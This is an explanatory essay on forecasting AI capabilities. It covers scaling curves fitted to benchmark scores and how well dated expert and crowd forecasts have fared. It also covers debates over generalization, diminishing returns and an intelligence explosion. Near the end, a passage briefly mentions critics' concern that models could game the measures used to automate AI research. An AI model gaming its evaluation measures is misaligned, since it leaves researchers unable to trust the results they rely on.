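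Du and colleagues later found that scores follow the loss, but that MMLU scores start to rise only once the loss falls below a threshold. Someone who had results only from models whose loss was still above it would have forecast no progress on MMLU.

### Forecasting the best score from the amount of pretraining

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) relate scores directly to pretraining compute, without using the loss. They ask how well a model can do after good post-training, given the number of arithmetic operations used in its pretraining. They combined about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard of models with downloadable weights, with their own tests of another 2,400 models.

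For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

attainable score = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *βz*)))

In this formula, *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve and *y*₀ + *L* is the highest. Each curve was placed so that about 98% of models scored at or below it. If the curves had followed the single best model at each level of computing, one freak result could have determined the forecast.

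| Test | What it covers | Attainable score with 10²⁴ operations | Newer models against the older curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Somewhat above it at first |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | As predicted |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten options | 56.3% | As predicted |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the MATH test | 53.9% | Above it |
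| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | As predicted |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | As predicted |

Zhang and colleagues grouped the leaderboard's models into four consecutive periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked what share of the next period's models scored at or below it. The coverage error, which is the difference between that share and the intended 98%, stayed within two percentage points on four tests. On MATH, however, the best attainable score for the same amount of pretraining kept rising.

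A coverage error of two points can mean that 4% of newer models beat the curve, twice the intended 2%, and it doesn't measure by how much they beat it. A flat line that didn't depend on computing had an average error of 3.6 points across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Part of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from how little changed between neighbouring periods, most of which lasted only three months. The researchers also compared models only within the range of computing that the earlier period covered, so the result doesn't establish that anyone can forecast how a much larger model would perform.

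A longer test uses the additional models, which came out between April 2024 and March 2026 and include new families such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Their best scores still mostly stayed below the curves from the leaderboard, and MATH was again the main exception.

Post-training explains much of the contrast between mathematics and the other tests. Models straight out of pretraining scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on MATH. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better training methods can thus make a small model very good at competition mathematics, but broad knowledge still seems to require a larger model.

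The leaderboard's scoring may also hide gains from longer reasoning. Models write their own answers on MATH and IFEval, but on the four stable tests the leaderboard compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model cannot write out its reasoning. The four stable curves are therefore a poor guide to how well reasoning models can answer the same questions.

Reinforcement learning has no public formula comparable to the one for pretraining, a point Patel raised in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Outsiders can therefore forecast the effects of more pretraining better than those of more reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning seems to matter more in mathematics.

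### How dated forecasts have turned out

Researchers can also ask people to commit to a number and a date instead of fitting a formula. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began such a contest in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The table also includes a later Hypermind forecast and a survey from around the end of 2024, which Epoch AI analyses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

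| Date forecast | Test | Median or central forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% | Too low |
| June 2023 | MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| End of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
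| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |

The forecasters gave probabilities for a range of scores in 2022, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of their forecasts. Few experts would have done better. Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecasts too optimistic, and at least one person had called the test pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. By contrast, progress on an image-recognition test with deliberately misleading pictures was slightly slower than forecast.

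The MATH result also depended on chance timing. Google published Minerva's score, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecast fell due. If the forecast had been due a day earlier, its prediction of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt did better with his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He correctly listed larger models and better step-by-step reasoning as sources of improvement, but forgot that larger models are usually also trained on more text. In the same period, Hypermind's forecasters predicted far too low a score on MMLU for a second time.

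Another group made similar mistakes in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities they assigned to what later happened:

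| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on energy and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. That isn't strong evidence for extending trends in AI, since many of the non-AI questions were about things that change slowly. Bommarito and Katz's 2022 forecast for the bar exam was too cautious as well.

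### Why the 2025 forecasts were closer

Most of the 421 people in the survey for 2025 had found it through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They weren't a typical group, and people who expect fast progress are less likely to underestimate it the way forecasters did in 2021.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of participants answered after the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those participants could forecast a score of 40% much more easily than people who answered when the best score was 2%.

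Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, where their predictions were too low. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected them to rise quickly towards the maximum, as they had on other tests.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that time horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, because models had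 improved at coding faster than they expected.

### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in January. Within weeks, the ones on software already looked much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She had also named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought models had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her view of them on 13 August:

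| Area | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game: probably done | Make a game as good as an admired example: not yet |
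| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

"Done in spirit" means that models had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra judged that models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Her probabilities may still prove accurate overall. They imply that models would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and models had managed about four by mid-August. Her larger error was in how she expected progress to be spread across areas, since mathematics ran far ahead while nobody had seen a model organise a party from start to finish.

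### Will gains spread to other tasks?

People who expect gains to continue across many tasks argue that general methods produce general improvements. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Both proved useful for many other tasks. In the February interview, Amodei said progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, largely agrees that training on checkable tasks carries over to others, though less strongly.

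As expected, models have so far improved greatly at common-sense questions, legal work and freelance projects. But this doesn't imply equal gains on every task. Factual recall, for example, improved much less with GPT-5 than general capability did.

Others expect gains to come mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. The best argument for this is that reinforcement learning depends on reliable scores that are easy to produce, and these exist mainly in mathematics and code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes models completing software jobs that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy to check. METR's main estimate was that the best public model at about that time could complete tasks that take people 12 hours.

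In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that such gains will spread far. He compares AI companies to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and hopes to make a living selling mathematical advice. If intelligence is largely made up of many separate skills, developers will have to work on each one.

Cotra's results fit the prediction that models would improve at mathematics first and at organising events much later. The prediction looks weaker for creative work, because models have improved quickly at the design and video projects in the Remote Labor Index. How easily work can be checked seems to affect how soon models improve at it more than whether they improve at all.

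### Will known methods run out?

In a draft written in July 2021, nost expected larger language models to be useful but "banal". They wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. By the time the draft came out that November, nost no longer fully endorsed it. As a forecast of what models would do, it has failed badly, since several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. However, nost was writing about larger models that only learned to predict text, and developers have since added reinforcement learning on reasoning.

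Marcus' similar view that language models lack something essential has had a mixed record. Later models no longer made the mistakes he published, as Alexander had predicted, but people keep finding new ones.

The argument is now about cost. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but calculate that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also think new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam argued in September that diminishing returns would reduce the effect of automating research, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet.

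Naam's second claim has held up poorly, because METR has since found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. His point about rising costs is harder to dismiss, and the scaling formula also implies that costs rise. But rising costs would slow progress only once companies stop increasing their spending fast enough. That hasn't happened, so the argument hasn't really been tested yet.

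### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by October 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves training, which they can measure. METR also attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which suggested that the process had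 begun.

Critics replied that most of the work is in choosing a measure that models can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have several, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The loss is the easiest of these to measure and forecast, but nost showed that it is an uncertain guide to ability.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, of AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

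They differ mainly over whether AI can speed up AI research enormously without more computing power or real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this. He still forecasts ambitious progress for 2027, with models that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Test scores so far do little to settle the disagreement. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions likewise had no clear link to beliefs about long-term risks.

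### What a trend in scores leaves open

Hanson lists several explanations for Anthropic's faster gains besides a lasting acceleration, including a single jump, training aimed at the measures, and a shift of computing towards reinforcement learning. All of them could produce similar scores for a year and very different ones afterwards, so the trends in the analyses of acceleration can't be projected with much confidence.

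Forecasters also can't tell much from early scores about where a curve will level off. Suppose a test's best score rises from 5% to 10% after six months and 20% after a year. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% fits those scores well and predicts 54% after two years and 85% after three. A curve with a ceiling of 60% fits almost equally well and predicts 44% and 56%.

The test of common sense supports a firmer forecast than the test of law. On SimpleBench, the odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing, have grown by about 12% a month since GPT-4 Turbo. If that continued, the top score would rise from GPT-6 Astra's 83.6% to about 95% by September 2027, though faulty questions could make such a score impossible. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, extending the rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra gives an all-pass score of nearly 80% by November 2027. But that rise was only borderline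 evidence of any improvement, so a forecast of no change fits the data almost as well.

Forecasts are weakest for tasks unlike the ones tested. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether a model that won Olympiad gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just one more benchmark. Models reached gold level in 2025 and still couldn't do most jobs, and in *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, Patel accepts that Sanderson was right.

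Commercial success doesn't follow directly from test scores either. The people who forecast the 2025 benchmarks fairly well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.
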